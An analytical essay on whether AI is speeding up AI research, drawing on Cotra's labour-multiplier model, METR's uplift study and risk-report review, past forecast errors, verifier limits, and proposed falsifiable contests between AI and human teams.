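In September, Anthropic reported no sustained doubling in its pace of development attributable to AI. But METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that models from as early as July may already have crossed the company's early warning threshold, though METR agrees that catastrophic risks from them were low.

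Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, raises a more basic objection to any claim about how fast AI is improving. Unlike a thermometer, no scale of AI ability has equal units. If yearly scores go from 10 to 20 to 40, the second gain is twice the first, but on a logarithmic scale the two gains are equal. Both scales rank the models in the same order, so whether AI improved twice as fast in the second year depends partly on the choice of scale. The claim that AI will outperform human teams doesn't have this problem, because it depends only on which side does better.

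### What a doubling implies about researchers

Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up Anthropic's researchers by much more. She did not work on the assessment and had not seen the redacted evidence.

Progress comes from more training compute and from better algorithms. Let *s* be the share that normally comes from algorithms. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, then for overall progress to go *a* times as fast, algorithms have to improve *k* times as fast, where

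*k* = 1 + (*a* − 1)/*s*.

When *a* is 2 and *s* is between a half and two thirds, *k* is between 3 and 2.5, which matches Cotra's estimate.

Researchers also need computing to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labour and experimental computing matter equally, so that multiplying labour by four only doubles the rate of discovery. Speeding up discovery by a factor of *k* therefore takes *k*² times as much labour. To allow for uncertainty, she takes *k* as 2 to 3, which means four to nine times as much labour. She raises this to about ten times because faster research uses up the easy discoveries sooner. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve times.

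Cotra calls the result very uncertain, and it is sensitive to the inputs. If *a* is 1.4, METR's lower figure, and half of progress comes from algorithms, *k* is 1.8 and the first estimate of the labour increase falls to about three times. The weight given to labour matters as much. If *k* is 2.5, raising that weight from 0.5 to 0.7 gives an increase of 2.5^(1/0.7), or about 3.7 times, while lowering it to 0.3 gives about 21 times.

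Cotra likens a tenfold speed-up to giving each researcher ten days of work time for every calendar day. She stresses that this differs from having ten times as many researchers, because large teams lose time coordinating. She thinks Anthropic probably couldn't have achieved this speed-up however many people it hired. If the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

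METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a small experiment that could help check such estimates. METR randomly assigned people to use either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6, and gave each person eight hours of active work to speed up a model-training program. Those with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that the others reached in eight, so they were 1.8 times as fast. This is the gain from using Fable 5 instead of Opus 4.6, so it doesn't contradict Cotra's estimate of the total gain from using AI. Adding a third group that worked without AI would show the total gain for this task.

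### The record of forecasts

Sceptics have often expected progress to slow. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compares 18 months of forecasts with what happened. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress most. AI experts did better but were still too cautious. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected in six months tended to take between six and 18 months.

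Forecasts were furthest off in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate was that AI would solve a problem as hard as the Millennium problems in about 2054, but it did so in September 2026. Todd had expected AI to reach 32% on the FrontierMath benchmark by the end of 2026, and it reached 94% by September.

These errors are a good reason to distrust confident predictions that progress is about to stop. They are weaker evidence that current forecasts are also too low, because forecasters learn from their mistakes and can overcorrect. In January, Cotra's median forecast for the longest time horizon at the end of 2026 was 24 hours. Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours within weeks, and in March she guessed that the year-end figure would exceed 100 hours. METR's measurement of 27 hours in November was much closer to her first forecast, although it used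 a different set of tasks and covered only public models.

Some forecasts were too high from the start. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had been about 65% as fast as in *AI 2027*, their scenario for the arrival of superintelligence. They later raised this estimate to 75%. Most forecasters were right that AI would not yet have large effects on economic output or employment.

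There is at least one specific reason to expect a slowdown. *METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, predicted that horizons would return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning made up a sizable share of computing budgets. Developers can rapidly increase a small part of their budget, but a large part can't keep growing much faster than the whole. Growth had not slowed by November. Progress over the next year seems very likely, but the claim about all human teams requires progress to continue until AI can beat the strongest team.

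### When more copies help

Repeated attempts help most when a reliable checker can identify a correct answer. A proof checker can do this, which is why OpenAI could make good use of about 10,000 agents on the Navier–Stokes problem.

Extra attempts are much less useful when the scorer makes mistakes. Let *p* be the chance that an attempt is right and *f* the chance that the scorer accepts a wrong one. If the scorer always accepts right answers, the expected share of accepted answers that are right is

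*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

This formula doesn't include the number of attempts. If *p* is 0.001 and the scorer accepts one wrong answer in 100, only about 9% of accepted answers are right, whether the AI makes a thousand attempts or a billion. For most accepted answers to be right, the scorer has to accept fewer than about one wrong answer in 1,000. METR's researchers had to judge the AI-designed evaluations themselves, so their work would have grown in proportion to the number of designs.

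Copies can also divide up a job if its parts can be done separately. METR doesn't count 1,000 separate one-hour problems as a 1,000-hour task, because 1,000 people or copies could finish them in an hour. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where a second copy doesn't help much because each repair reveals new problems that make sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried.

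Cotra argues that longer tasks are easier to divide. Several people can't usefully share an hour of debugging, but they can build different parts of a month-long project. She suspects that most very large software projects are "a bunch of few-week tasks in a trenchcoat". If that were entirely true, AI agents that could reliably do 80-hour tasks could take on a project of any size, with some agents managing others.

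She thinks this probably won't fully work, because people on a project benefit from understanding all of it. Dividing a six-month project cleanly enough for workers without that understanding might take two months. But she expects it to work for a surprisingly large class of software projects, since agents are cheap and patient enough to keep far more detailed records than people do.

Cotra's argument also limits what time horizons can show about teams. Genewein and colleagues' group of tens of thousands of experts working for ten years would put in at least 200 million hours (10,000 people × 10 years × 2,000 hours a year). At the November pace, the horizon would grow from 27 hours to 200 million in just under seven years. Nobody could afford to time people on tasks of that size, and by her reasoning hours of labour would stop being a good measure of difficulty long before then. One of her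 colleagues has proposed using the calendar time that a large team would need instead.

Some steps take the same time however many copies of an AI are working. Kapoor and colleagues call advanced AI transformative, but expect the pace of its effects on society to depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on what AI can do. In *The neglected quadrant in AI strategy* (2026), Neely recounts one of their examples, which is that clinical trials may still take years even if AI speeds up drug discovery. If discovery takes four years and trials take eight, making discovery ten times as fast shortens the whole process from 12 years to 8.4.

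Waiting for trials can reduce a huge advantage in speed to a modest advantage in results. A human team would have to wait for the same trials, so this doesn't show that people would beat AI. Kapoor and colleagues want to reform slow institutions, so the delays may also shrink.

### Measuring ability above the human level

AI becomes harder for people to judge as it improves. Manheim uses chess as an example in *We Can't Always Measure Superhuman Capability*. In 1970, grandmasters could have ranked chess programs by grading their moves. By the late 1990s this would have stopped working, because the moves grandmasters preferred weren't always the ones that won. Chess programs can still be ranked easily by having them play each other.

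Many fields have no such contest, and their tests score an AI by how often it agrees with experts. If the experts are right 90% of the time, an AI that is always right will agree with them on 90% of the cases. An AI that copies the experts, mistakes included, will agree with them on every case and score higher.

Manheim describes an AI that detects a cancer no doctor can see on the scan. The test would count this as an error unless someone checked a year later whether the cancer had become visible. A better treatment could be even harder to recognise, because if it went against accepted practice, doctors would refuse to use it and nobody would see the result.

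AI could therefore surpass people in some fields without anyone being able to prove it. But if supporters use this to dismiss every comparison that AI loses, no result could count against their claim. They can avoid this problem by choosing a scoring method that doesn't depend on expert opinion and agreeing in advance to accept its results.

### A forecast that could fail

A supporter who wants a testable claim has to name the field, the comparator, the budget, the scorer, the date and a result that would prove the forecast wrong. The table gives two examples, the first about work that is easy to score and the second about evaluation design, which METR found AI to be weak at.

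| Part | Inference engines | Evaluations of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast | An AI working alone will write a more profitable engine than the engineers | An AI working alone will design evaluations that predict failures better than the researchers' |
| Comparator | Ten engineers chosen by SGLang's developers, working without language models | Ten researchers who have published widely used evaluations, working without language models |
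| Budget | Six months and $1.5 million in labour or model fees for each side, plus equal computing | One month and $240,000 for each side, plus equal computing |
| Scorer | Simulated income from hidden traffic, on three models that neither side has seen | How well the evaluations predict which of 20 new AI systems fail most often in their first six months of use |
| Date | 31 December 2027 | 31 December 2028 |
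| Refuting result | The engineers' engine earns at least as much on two of the three models | The researchers' evaluations predict the failures at least as well |

The human budgets are based on a rate of $150 an hour. Neither scorer relies on which design experts prefer, so work better than the experts' own could score higher than theirs on both.

METR's evidence supports the first forecast more strongly than the second. Forecasters should give each its own probability, because being 95% sure of the first and 55% sure of the second is very different from being 95% sure of both. Both forecasts also depend on someone paying for the contest. Alexander lists conditional questions like these among the open challenges for AI forecasters, so these systems' success on ordinary questions doesn't yet make them reliable here.

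If AI won the first contest, a critic could still say that a hundred engineers would have done better than ten. The supporter could then make another forecast, for a contest against a hundred engineers, with $15 million for each side.
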